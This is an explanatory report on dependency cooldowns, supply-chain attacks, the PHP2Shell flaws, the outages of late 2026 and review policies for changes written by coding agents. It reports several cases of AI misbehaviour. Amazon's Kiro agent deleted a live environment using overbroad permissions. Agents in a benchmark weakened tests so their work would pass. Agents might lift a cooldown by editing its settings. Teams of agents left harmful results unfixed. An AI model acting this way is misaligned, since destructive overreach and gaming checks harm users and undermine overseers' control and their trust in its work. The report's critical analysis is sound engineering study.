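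For an ordinary bug, waiting works only if another user encounters it, reports it and gets it fixed before the wait ends. That is likely for an obvious crash in a popular package, but unlikely for the HTTP client with the three-second timeout if only one company uses it, since no outside users would install the update first. Companies often exempt their own packages from cooldowns anyway. A cooldown on packages also does not delay configuration that a supplier pushes to running machines.

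### What happens if everybody waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that cooldowns work only because other people don't use them. Users who have never heard of the setting become unpaid testers, and when attackers break into their machines, everyone else learns to avoid the release. Waiting may be sensible for one project, but as a standard practice it makes each project's safety depend on other people being attacked first. It could also stop working if everybody waited the same seven days, because no one would have tried the release by then.

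The usual reply is that most attacks can be discovered without anyone falling victim first. Security firms scan new releases as they appear, whether or not anyone has installed them. The maintainer of a hijacked package may also notice a release they didn't make. A commenter in an online discussion of *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* says the main purpose of the delay is to give maintainers time to warn users about a stolen maintainer login. Even the free-rider critique includes the concession that scanners are getting good and would benefit from more time.

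This reply is convincing for malware that scanners can recognise, but much less so for ordinary bugs and well-hidden backdoors, which people tend to find by using the software. If every project waited exactly seven days, such a fault would reach all of them on the eighth day instead of the first. It would be better for projects to wait different lengths of time, with some taking the release after one day and others after three or seven. This would resemble a staged rollout, except that nobody would be in charge of stopping it.

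The registry could delay new releases instead. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* proposes an upload queue, in which a registry accepts a new release but holds it for some days before offering it to the public. Meanwhile, scanners examine the release, volunteers test it, and the registry tells all the package's maintainers that it is coming. A maintainer whose login had been stolen would get a warning before any user was harmed. Nobody would have to configure anything, and the delay would also apply when a developer runs a single install command outside any project.

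Debian has worked roughly like this for decades. A new package version goes into a distribution named unstable and normally moves to the next one, testing, after two to ten days. Debian's security team can speed up urgent fixes. The community-run Ruby server gem.coop offers an address that holds new packages back for 48 hours, though it is still a trial service. A queue at npm or PyPI would need staff to decide which releases may skip it. One proposal in the free-rider critique is to charge companies for faster review, which would still include all the automatic checks.

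Scott Takes' *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* opens with developers in Melbourne who ran npm install at the start of work on 31 March 2026, the day attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript HTTP client. In a phased rollout, the registry would offer each release to a growing share of users. If it started with 1%, an attack discovered during that phase would reach at most 1% of users, and the risk would not fall on whoever happened to be at work. Some users would still have to install each release first. One reply to the proposal suggests instead showing a new release only to security scanners until they approve it. That would spare the 1%, but scanners are unlikely to flag an ordinary bug such as a three-second timeout, so a registry would need both methods to catch bugs as well as malware.

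### The settings and their gaps

Five JavaScript package managers added cooldowns in the six months to February 2026, and the main Python installers have them too. The table covers two package managers and the two best-known dependency bots.

| Tool | Setting | Wait unless someone changes it | Documented weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | min-release-age, since version 11.10.0 | None | Has to download much larger package records to learn release dates |
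| pnpm | minimumReleaseAge, since version 10.16 | One day in recent versions | Older versions ignore the setting without a warning |
| Dependabot | cooldown | Three days | Can read a misleading date for GitHub Actions |
| Renovate | minimumReleaseAge | Three days for npm packages, in its "best practices" configuration | Skipped the wait after a rebase request, until version 44.79.0 |

pnpm's one-day default comes from a forum comment by eranation, who cites pnpm's documentation. pnpm counts in minutes, so a developer who enters 7 in the hope of a week gets seven minutes. Its setting covers transitive dependencies as well as direct ones.

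The bots' settings control only the pull requests the bots open. A developer who runs an install command by hand can still get a version that is ten minutes old, unless the package manager has its own cooldown. The wait also applies only when a tool chooses a version. For example, Ruby's Bundler will install a malicious release that is already in the lockfile, however new it is.

A cooldown can also fail to hold back a new release. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot measures a release's age from the date of the commit behind it, so a commit made 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. Git lets whoever makes a commit choose its date, so an attacker could choose an old one. A notice in Dependabot's issue tracker raises this problem. *One Small Bug* (Nesbitt, 2026), a satirical story about a coding agent, links to that notice, to a Renovate security advisory and to a postmortem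 by Nx, a maker of build tools. According to the advisory, Renovate's bot skipped the wait whenever someone asked it to rebase a pull request (redo it on top of the project's latest code). The postmortem is about a project that had set a cooldown but used a version of pnpm too old to recognise it.

People also make mistakes in the settings. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot between July 2025 and April 2026, and found 135 early adopters of its cooldown, or about 9%. The study excluded another repository whose owners had written "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4". Dependabot didn't recognise the name, so it didn't delay any updates.

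Adopters set 64.3% of general delays to seven days. Few seem to have calculated this figure themselves. Of 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a linter, a program that checks configuration files for known problems. One linter, zizmor, by default flags any Dependabot delay shorter than seven days. Under 10% of the configurations used Dependabot's separate delays for major, minor and patch releases. Dependabot has since made a three-day delay the default for everyone, which probably protects more projects than the optional setting did.

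### Whether coding agents keep to the wait

A package manager enforces its cooldown whether a person or an agent runs the command. If a project sets a seven-day cooldown for npm and an agent runs npm install there, npm skips a version released yesterday. But an agent doesn't go through Dependabot or Renovate when it adds a package, so a cooldown set only in those bots doesn't apply. An agent that starts a new project, or works in a fresh container without the user's settings, may have no cooldown.

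When an install fails because a release is too new, an agent could also bypass the wait by adding the package to the list of exceptions or setting the wait to zero. Both are small edits to files that the agent can usually change. No published experiment seems to have measured how often agents do this. Some agents in the upgrade benchmark DEPBENCH weakened tests to make their work pass, so it would be unwise to assume that agents will never bypass the wait. A company can keep agents from changing the rule by routing every install through its own copy of the registry, which withholds new releases.

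Telling the agent to avoid new releases is a weaker safeguard. Sharma and colleagues note that asking an agent to use the latest version sometimes works but guarantees nothing, and asking it to wait is presumably no more reliable. Their tool, YUL, which rejects stale version ranges, can also conflict with a cooldown. Suppose version 3.0.6 of the Python package pandas came out yesterday and the project has a seven-day cooldown. If an agent writes "pandas<3", YUL rejects it as stale and suggests a range that starts at 3.0.6. The install then fails because 3.0.6 is still in its cooldown and no older version fits the range. If the agent had written "pandas>=2", YUL would have accepted it and the package manager would have installed the newest version that was at least a week old. YUL could avoid the conflict by comparing each choice with the newest release that has passed the cooldown.

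Agents also download skills (pages of instructions), which can carry malicious commands. If an agent copies a skill straight from a website, no package manager checks its age.

### PHP2Shell: attackers who didn't wait

In October 2026, waiting a week to update would have been dangerous for anyone running PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10. Poireault's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026) reports that the details leaked a day before PHP's developers had planned to publish them along with the fixes.

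Some attackers knew about the flaws even earlier. Amazon recorded an attempt to use them four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the fixes appeared on 21 October. Such activity can be mostly probing. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

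Governments urged everyone to install the fixes immediately (Kovacs, 2026, *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). A server under a strict seven-day cooldown would have stayed open to attack until 28 October, eleven days after the first attempts. Many operators lost time for other reasons. According to InfoQ, they spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to check that it was installed. Many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, so their owners had put off updates for much longer than any cooldown would.

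Most tools have an exception for such cases. Dependabot's security updates skip the cooldown, and for pnpm and Yarn it also turns off the package manager's own wait. Hex, the package manager for the language Elixir, lifts its cooldown when the version a project already uses has a published security warning. But these exceptions work only if there is a published warning that the tool can read. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, or before the warning is ready, the cooldown still applies, and attackers can compare the two versions to work out what changed. An exception based on release notes would be worse, because an attacker could label a malicious release an urgent security fix.

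### The outages of November 2026

Installing updates too quickly can also cause failures. In the week from 12 November 2026, the Microsoft 365 outage was followed by a nationwide halt to flight departures in the United States and failures at large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with the talks, reported that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that that week's outages came from rushed fixes for flaws found by AI. The sources said the organisations had installed so many fixes at once that they temporarily overwhelmed their systems. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats the report but notes that The Next Web had not verified it.

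Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had a one-in-1,000 chance of disrupting a company's systems, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disruption in a month would rise from about 16% to 75%. This exaggerates the danger for a typical company, because few run every affected product, but it leaves out the effect of having less time to test each fix.

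#### What the organisations said in public

On 17 November, Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, gave a preliminary account of the outages in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026). He saw no sign of a cyberattack and said the evidence so far pointed to legitimate efforts to secure systems. He said AI was finding flaws in large numbers of systems at unprecedented speed, and that the pressure to fix them quickly, sometimes all at once, could strain systems not designed for it. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) notes that Warner named no affected system and established no common cause. Warner's spokesperson went further and linked the NSA and bank outages to botched fixes, according to Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026).

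The NSA blamed scheduled routine maintenance in its statement and didn't mention AI. The Federal Aviation Administration, which halted the flights, found that excess data had flooded its communications network. It was examining two sites, including one where a contractor had been installing a new router. Microsoft had hardly rushed the July fix behind its own outage. The rushed-fix explanation has the best support in the case of the banks. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on the record that real-time security patching had caused the bank's recent glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*).

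Administration officials say the outages were not connected. They and the banks could both be right, because even if no single fault or attacker linked the outages, several organisations may have been rushing out fixes in the same weeks for fear of the same AI tools. In the variance formula, a shared deadline raises ρ even when the organisations share no software. But the public explanations for the flights and Microsoft 365 don't fit this account, and several large failures in one week can also be a coincidence.

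#### What AI did and what people did

AI's role in finding the flaws, writing the fixes and deploying them are separate questions, although the headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, blames AI for the outages. AI found many of the flaws, including the two in PHP that researchers reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Whether AI wrote the fixes is mostly unknown, and none of these accounts shows that a fix written by AI caused an outage. People did much of the deployment. Bank of America had disclosed in October that 1,000 contractors and 3,000 of its own staff were fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Some reports use the phrase "AI patching", which can mean that AI installed the fixes or only that it found the flaws.

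The outages therefore suggest that finding flaws has become faster than testing and installing the fixes, but they are poor evidence about the quality of code from agents. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that an AI may find a flaw in seconds without any information on what else the fix will break, while the person who approves the fix sees only a recommendation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance expects the number of fixes to peak and then fall as the backlog of old flaws shrinks. He compares an outage caused by a fix to closing a cracked bridge for repair, which is disruptive but much better than a collapse.

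### How long a wait makes sense

A simple model makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose a project is offered a release that fixes a security flaw. The release itself may be malicious or badly broken, but until the project installs it, attackers can use the flaw in the old version. The expected loss L from waiting d days is

L(d) = bC·e^(−d/τ) + hK·d

- b is the chance that the release is bad, and C is what it costs to install a bad release.
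- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the average number of days before somebody discovers a bad release and the registry withdraws it.
- h is the chance per day that an attacker exploits the flaw in the old version, and K is what that costs.

If a bad release is equally likely to be discovered on any day, the chance that it is still available after d days is e^(−d/τ). The first part of the formula therefore shrinks as the project waits, while the second part grows by hK every day. The best moment to install is when one more day of waiting would add as much risk as it removes:

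(bC/τ)·e^(−d/τ) = hK

Solving for d gives the best delay:

d* = τ·ln(bC/(τhK))

Suppose τ is two days, b is one in 10,000 and C is $10 million, so bC is $1,000. Suppose also that h is one in 20,000 per day and K is $1 million, so hK is $50 a day. The best delay, d*, is then 2 × ln(1,000/100), or about 4.6 days. If exploitation becomes ten times as likely, hK rises to $500 a day and the best delay falls to 2 × ln(1,000/1,000), which is zero. If exploitation is even more likely, the formula gives a negative number, which means the project should install the update at once.

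| Days of waiting | Expected loss, hK = $50 | Expected loss, hK = $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $657 | $1,107 |
| 3 | $373 | $1,723 |
| 4.6 | $330 | $2,400 |
| 7 | $380 | $3,530 |
| 21 | $1,050 | $10,500 |

In the ordinary case, it makes little difference whether a project waits three days or seven, since both are within about $50 of the best result. A 21-day wait, which the security company Snyk builds into its automatic upgrades, would be slightly worse than no wait for this release. In the urgent case, a week's delay more than triples the loss. A project therefore gains much more from a reliable exception for urgent fixes than from fine-tuning the wait. If a release fixes no security flaw, hK is zero and the model sets no limit on the wait, though the next urgent fix will be harder to install if the project never updates.

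Slower discovery of bad releases doesn't always justify a longer wait. With bC and hK as in the ordinary case, the best delay is about 11 hours if people find bad releases in two hours on average. If discovery takes 20 days on average, the best delay is zero, because each day of waiting removes too little risk to justify the wait. The best delay never exceeds 7.4 days, whatever the average discovery time τ.

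The dollar figures are invented, and the model is heavily simplified. It treats the chance of discovery as the same every day, but people find most malicious releases within hours and a few only after weeks. It also treats h as constant, although exploitation often becomes more likely once a fix is public. Finally, it assumes that a project's delay doesn't affect τ, which the free-rider objection disputes. If people discovered bad releases only by installing them and every project waited, discovery would not begin until the wait ended, and the first part of the formula would stay at $1,000 however long they waited.

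The calculation in *dependency cooldown considered harmful* comes out against a fixed wait. It shows an eight-day cooldown is worthwhile only if a supply-chain attack does about 12,000 times as much damage as an ordinary flaw. Its author thinks few services outside areas such as payments, identity and cryptocurrency come close to that, and recommends adopting releases quickly but checking them thoroughly. The formula above gives the same break-even point if h is about 1,500 times as large as b. In the example, h is half of b. The two calculations therefore disagree mainly about how often releases are malicious and how often attackers exploit old flaws, so a project deciding whether to wait needs estimates of both for the packages it uses.

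## Do changes written by agents need their own review and canarying?

A canary or a cooldown works the same way whether a person, a bot or a coding agent wrote the change. Some engineers still want stricter rules only for changes written by agents. Amazon reportedly introduced such a rule in March 2026 after a series of outages, but the company then denied it.

### Amazon's outages and the disputed rule

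In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to Cost Explorer, a live system that shows customers what they spend on AWS. Four people told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The interruption affected users in mainland China. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. This time it had the permissions of the engineer operating it, which were broader than they should have been.

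Amazon blamed the permissions, calling the interruption a user error that could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It stressed that only one service in one of its 39 regions had failed, and that no customer had asked about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

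The two accounts are largely compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent then chose to delete. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same, though many would have hesitated before wiping a live system to fix it. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production, a restriction that applies whether a person or an agent wrote the change.

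Three months later, four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping website in one week of March 2026, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. In the longest, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, gives figures for two of the four. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was partly responsible. On 5 March, the company lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without following the formal process for documenting and approving it.

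Amazon devoted part of its weekly retail technology meeting on 10 March to the outages. The briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note listed, as a contributing factor, new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not fully worked out its safeguards. Roytburg adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and that somebody had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

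Another Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, described the rule. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's infrastructure, reportedly wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), for *‘Proceed with caution’*, that these engineers did not need that sign-off.

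In a public reply, Amazon said that only one of the week's incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said the cause was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with the tool's inaccurate advice. Its other explanation, that its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have, is more convincing.

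Amazon did tighten its rules for code changes, but apparently for people and agents alike. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 Tier-1 systems, which can directly affect customers. Engineers changing them had to get two reviews, document the change in an internal approval tool and pass automated reliability checks. Treadwell called this "controlled friction". Amazon could therefore truthfully deny having a special approval rule for AI while making approval stricter. Whether the reported sign-off rule was ever in force remains unclear.

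That October, Amazon published new guidance on the role of its software engineers. Terkowitz (2026), who introduced it in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, writes that the company chose not to define good practice with AI because any definition would look outdated within a year. Amazon would rather judge engineers by long-term results, whichever tools they use. Those results arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends, so managers also look at the use of AI tools and the number of code changes and reviews. Terkowitz calls these measures deeply flawed but finds that they still correlate with results. The guidance asks engineers who find that AI does not help their work to document why, and the memo calls this "a finding, not a failing", as quoted by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*.

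### Why agents' changes might need stricter rules

The simplest argument for separate review is that agents can produce changes much faster than people can read them, and companies have not hired reviewers to match. In 2025, Amazon engineers described teams that had shrunk by half but were expected to produce as much as before, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. If reviewers now spend less time on each change, a special rule for agents could restore some of that time where the number of changes is growing fastest.

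Shared errors are a better reason to single out agents. Different agents make some of the same mistakes, and a reviewing agent built on a similar model may miss them. A senior engineer is likely to miss different things, and so may catch more of these mistakes than another automated reviewer would.

People may also approve agents' work too quickly. A developer who asks for a change, sees the tests pass and likes the summary has little reason to look for problems, and may merge the change without anyone else seeing it.

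Using agents to write changes can also make it less clear who is responsible for them. Someone who writes a change by hand usually knows why each line is there and can help when it fails. When an agent writes it, the person who asked for it may never have understood it, the reviewer may have assumed that person did, and the team that runs the service may have had no part in requesting or approving it. In the Kiro incident, whoever granted the permissions, the operator and the team that built the agent all had some part in the outcome. Requiring a signature would settle who answers for a change, but it wouldn't give that person the knowledge to repair it.

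### Why the author may be the wrong thing to regulate

The harm a change does depends on how far it reaches and how quickly engineers can undo it. In December 2021, faulty ordinary automation at AWS disrupted Disney's parks, Netflix and ticket sales for Adele, according to Fortune (2021). Four years later, the coding agent Kiro deleted a whole environment but interrupted only one reporting tool in one region. A company that based its review rules on who or what wrote a change would have examined Kiro's change closely and approved the more disruptive 2021 change with little review.

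Two Amazon outages in one week in March suggest the same thing. The outage that involved an AI tool lost the company 120,000 orders, and the one that followed a change made outside the approval process lost it more than fifty times as many. Two incidents can't establish a pattern, but a rule for AI-assisted changes would have targeted the smaller outage.

Such a rule also needs a reliable label for the changes it covers, and few companies have one. The engineer who followed the bad wiki advice made the change themselves, so the label "code written by AI" would not have applied. The label "AI-assisted" would have applied, but it would also apply to nearly everything at a company like Spotify, where developers working with an agent write the vast majority of pull requests. The rule would then cover almost all changes and exempt only the few made without AI.

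Engineers may also leave off the label "AI-assisted" if it means waiting a day for a senior colleague's review. Osmonbekov describes the opposite incentive at Amazon, where employees reportedly ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard of AI use, which the company shut down in May 2026.

The extra approval may also become a formality. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes what the reported rule would have required of senior staff. If one senior engineer signs for six colleagues who each submit eight agent-written changes a day, that engineer has 48 changes to approve. At ten minutes each, they fill an eight-hour day. If the engineer can spare only two hours, each change gets two and a half minutes. If one change in 200 has a serious fault, a faulty one comes up about every four days. Few people stay alert under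 those conditions, and the signature then mostly serves to assign blame.

These objections are strong against using authorship to decide how much checking a change gets, but weaker against the worry about shared errors. If agents in 300 repositories each write the same bad retry loop, each change has a small blast radius, so a rule based on blast radius would let them all through.

### How closely people review agents' work

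*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of figures on the review of agents' changes. It uses the same 33,596 pull requests that other researchers used to study agents' dependency choices, and reports how long each one stayed open before someone merged or rejected it. The team read 2,598 candidates for security work by hand and classed 1,293 as such, including fixes for vulnerabilities and changes to how users log in.

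Among closed pull requests, security changes stayed open for a median of 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (about seven minutes) for all others. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the security changes and 77.3% of the rest. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people review agents' work more closely when it concerns security.

That is probably true, but the overall medians exaggerate it. Broken down by agent, their figures show a much smaller difference.

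| Agent | Security changes, median hours open | Other changes, median hours open | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 23.76 | 7.68 | 3.1 |
| Copilot | 18.32 | 12.87 | 1.4 |
| Claude Code | 5.13 | 1.71 | 3.0 |
| Cursor | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.07 | 0.02 | about 3.5 |
| All agents | 3.92 | 0.11 | 36 |

No single agent's ratio is close to 36. Codex wrote a large share of all the pull requests but relatively few of the security ones, and people closed its pull requests within minutes whatever they contained. The security group therefore consists mostly of work by agents whose pull requests wait longer anyway. The mix of agents also affects the merge rates, because maintainers merged 87% of Codex's security changes but only half of Copilot's.

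Some of the seven-minute figure surely reflects haste, but the time a pull request stays open is a poor measure of how long anyone spent reading it. A developer may have read the change in Codex's own interface before opening the pull request, and a pull request that stays open for a day may have had only one minute of attention. The study also doesn't compare agents' pull requests with people's. Soualhi and Suleiman did, and found that agents' pull requests got less outside review. Together, the studies make hasty approval a real concern in open-source projects, though the data come from 2025 and a company with strict rules may look quite different.

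Reviewers do not seem to concentrate on the riskiest changes either. Among the security changes, those to configuration and compliance had the shortest median time open, at 0.86 hours, compared with 4.36 hours for dependency updates and 9.95 hours for new security features. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both broke many machines at once through configuration changes. The mix of agents may again explain part of the difference, because Codex did proportionally more configuration work than most of the others.

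Siddiq and colleagues also looked for signs that a security change would be rejected. Long titles were most clearly associated with rejection, and rejected changes were larger, averaging 2,720 lines compared with 1,873 for merged ones. Security terms in the title made almost no difference. These signs are weak, since a model that used them was right 58% of the time, while guessing "merged" every time would have been right about 61%. But if reviewers do go by size, they will check small edits less carefully, including edits like those behind the Debian and CrowdStrike failures.

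There is little evidence on reviewers' attention. Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' work. After the workers adopted AI tools, their time on email and chat more than doubled, and their time in uninterrupted work fell by 9%. Most of them were presumably not reviewing code, and a 9% fall is modest, but the analysis suggests that AI can't be counted on to free up the long stretches of uninterrupted time that careful review takes.

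### What surveys of AI outages can show

Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. As Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *AI code causes real world production outages*, 81% said their organisation had had an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months.

That figure could arise even if AI-assisted changes were exactly as safe as all the others. Suppose a company has ten production incidents in six months and uses AI for 15% of its changes. If AI makes no difference to safety, each incident has a 15% chance of involving an AI-assisted change, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. If the company used AI for half of its changes, the chance would be 99.9%. To learn anything about relative risk, Undo would have had to ask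 how many incidents came from changes made with and without AI, and how many changes of each kind there were.

The leaders also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, a finding that bears more directly on responsibility. This is the managers' impression, gathered by a company with a product to sell them, and a survey about code inherited from former colleagues might have produced a similar number. Still, Mark Williamson, Undo's chief technology officer, reasonably argues that when an agent produces a large part of an application in seconds, the engineer who maintains it may never acquire the detailed knowledge they would have gained by writing it.

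### Responsibility in teams of agents

Companies increasingly split work among several agents, with one planning, others writing and others reviewing. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that a team of agents usually handles safety less well than a single agent running on the same model, in large part because responsibility is unclear.

In their main experiment, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases. The business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to choose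 a balance.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight coders. They repeated most set-ups about 30 times for each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

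To find the cause, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Each coder tended to finish its own part and leave the complete program to another agent, even after seeing a harmful result that a single agent would have tried to correct. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, and the difference fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for those three behaviours.

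Review did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either, and neither did sending every concern to the manager. The best results came from naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and having the manager write a safety document before work began. On the sepsis task, this combination brought the teams back to the single agents' range.

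All the agents in these experiments were Claude models, and the tasks forced a choice between safety and money, which most dependency upgrades do not. The model that labelled the records also knew each run's final result, which may have biased its labels even though it was told to quote evidence. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The failed remedies are still informative because they closely resemble what companies do with agents' pull requests. A second agent that reviews each pull request separately may approve 800 edits that look sound without checking their combined effect on the fleet. Someone has to be responsible for checking that effect and have the power to stop the rollout.

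### Four policies for one upgrade

An example shows how differently the possible rules would work. Suppose an agent upgrades a logging library, which programs use to record what they do, in 800 services. The new version waits for the log server to confirm each message, which the old version didn't do. Forty of the services log so many messages that the waits add up and users' requests time out. Every service's tests use a stand-in log server that responds immediately, so all 800 pull requests pass.

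**The same rules for all.** Each repository applies its usual checks. If most repositories automatically merge updates that pass, the new version reaches all 800 services the same day and 40 fail.

**Sign-off by author type.** A senior engineer must approve each pull request because an agent wrote it. At five minutes each, the approvals take 67 hours. Each approver sees a new version number and some changed lines in a lockfile, which don't reveal the fault, so 40 services fail again. If the approvals took a week, somebody might notice the first failures and stop the remaining upgrades, but the services would then have been protected by the delay rather than the review. The same upgrade from a dependency bot or a script would need no sign-off.

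**Tiers by blast radius** give a change more checking the more services it reaches. This works only if the company rates the whole upgrade as one change. A system that rates each pull request separately will put all 800 in the lowest tier, because each is a small change to one service. Rated as one change to 800 services, the upgrade gets a two-hour review by somebody who knows the library, and then a canary of ten services. The reviewer may spot the new waiting behaviour in the release notes. If not, a random canary has a 40% chance of including at least one of the 40 vulnerable services. If it includes none, the other 790 services get the upgrade together.

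**Adding a limit on each run to the tiers** keeps the review the same, but one agent run may change only ten services before engineers see the results, then 40 more, then 150, then the remaining 600. The chance that the first 50 services include none of the vulnerable ones is 7%, and for the first 200 it is practically zero.

The table leaves out faults that reviewers catch by reading. The last column allows for missed failures by assuming that engineers have a 50% chance of noticing each broken service before the next group starts.

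| Policy | Extra time from people | Services broken on average, if engineers notice every failure | If they notice half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules for all | None | 40 | 40 |
| Sign-off by author type | 67 hours | 40 | 40 |
| Tiers by blast radius | 2 hours | 24 | 31 |
| Tiers plus a limit | 2 hours and three pauses to check results | 2 | 4 to 5 |

The limit provides most of the benefit here, and it doesn't require labeling changes as AI-written. It would protect the services equally well against a script. Its weakness is that it applies to "one agent run". If ten engineers each ask an agent for the same upgrade, ten runs could each change ten services at once, and a single agent could split its work in the same way. The deployment system should therefore count how many services are receiving the same new version, regardless of who started the work. The pauses also have to be shorter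 for urgent fixes. With an hour between groups, a patch for a flaw under attack would start reaching the last 600 services after three hours, which is an acceptable delay in most emergencies. Like any canary, the limit also wouldn't catch a fault that appears only at the end of the month.

None of the four policies would catch the 300 retry loops, because they don't come from one upgrade. Knowing the author helps here, but only after the first failure. If each change carries a record of the model, the request and the standing instructions behind it, engineers who find one bad loop can search for others with the same origin. People would also have less reason to hide their use of AI if the record never delayed their work. These are good reasons to label agents' changes, and much better ones than deciding who must sign off on them.

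### How many changes a fair comparison needs

Amazon's statement that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools would mean more if it had published the numbers, because even a sizeable difference is hard to detect. The usual formula for comparing two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of changes needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

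The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Suppose 0.5% of people's changes and 0.7% of agents' changes cause a failure, which would make agents' changes 40% riskier. The bracket is then about 0.0119, the squared difference is 0.000004, and n is about 23,000 changes in each group. Testing whether a sign-off rule cuts agents' failure rate from 0.7% to 0.5% would also take about 23,000 changes in each group.

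A large company makes that many changes in weeks, but the formula applies only if they fail independently. The 800 logging upgrades succeed or fail for the same reason, so they provide much less information than 800 unrelated changes. If all the changes came in batches of 800 with a correlation of only 0.1 within each batch, the company would need about 81 times as many, or 1.9 million in each group, by the variance formula for correlated failures.

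Failures that hit a whole fleet are rarer still. If they follow 1 in 10,000 changes made by people and 1.4 in 10,000 made by agents, detecting the same 40% difference takes about 1.2 million independent changes in each group. A company whose people and agents each make 10,000 changes a year to its shared components would need more than a century to collect that many.

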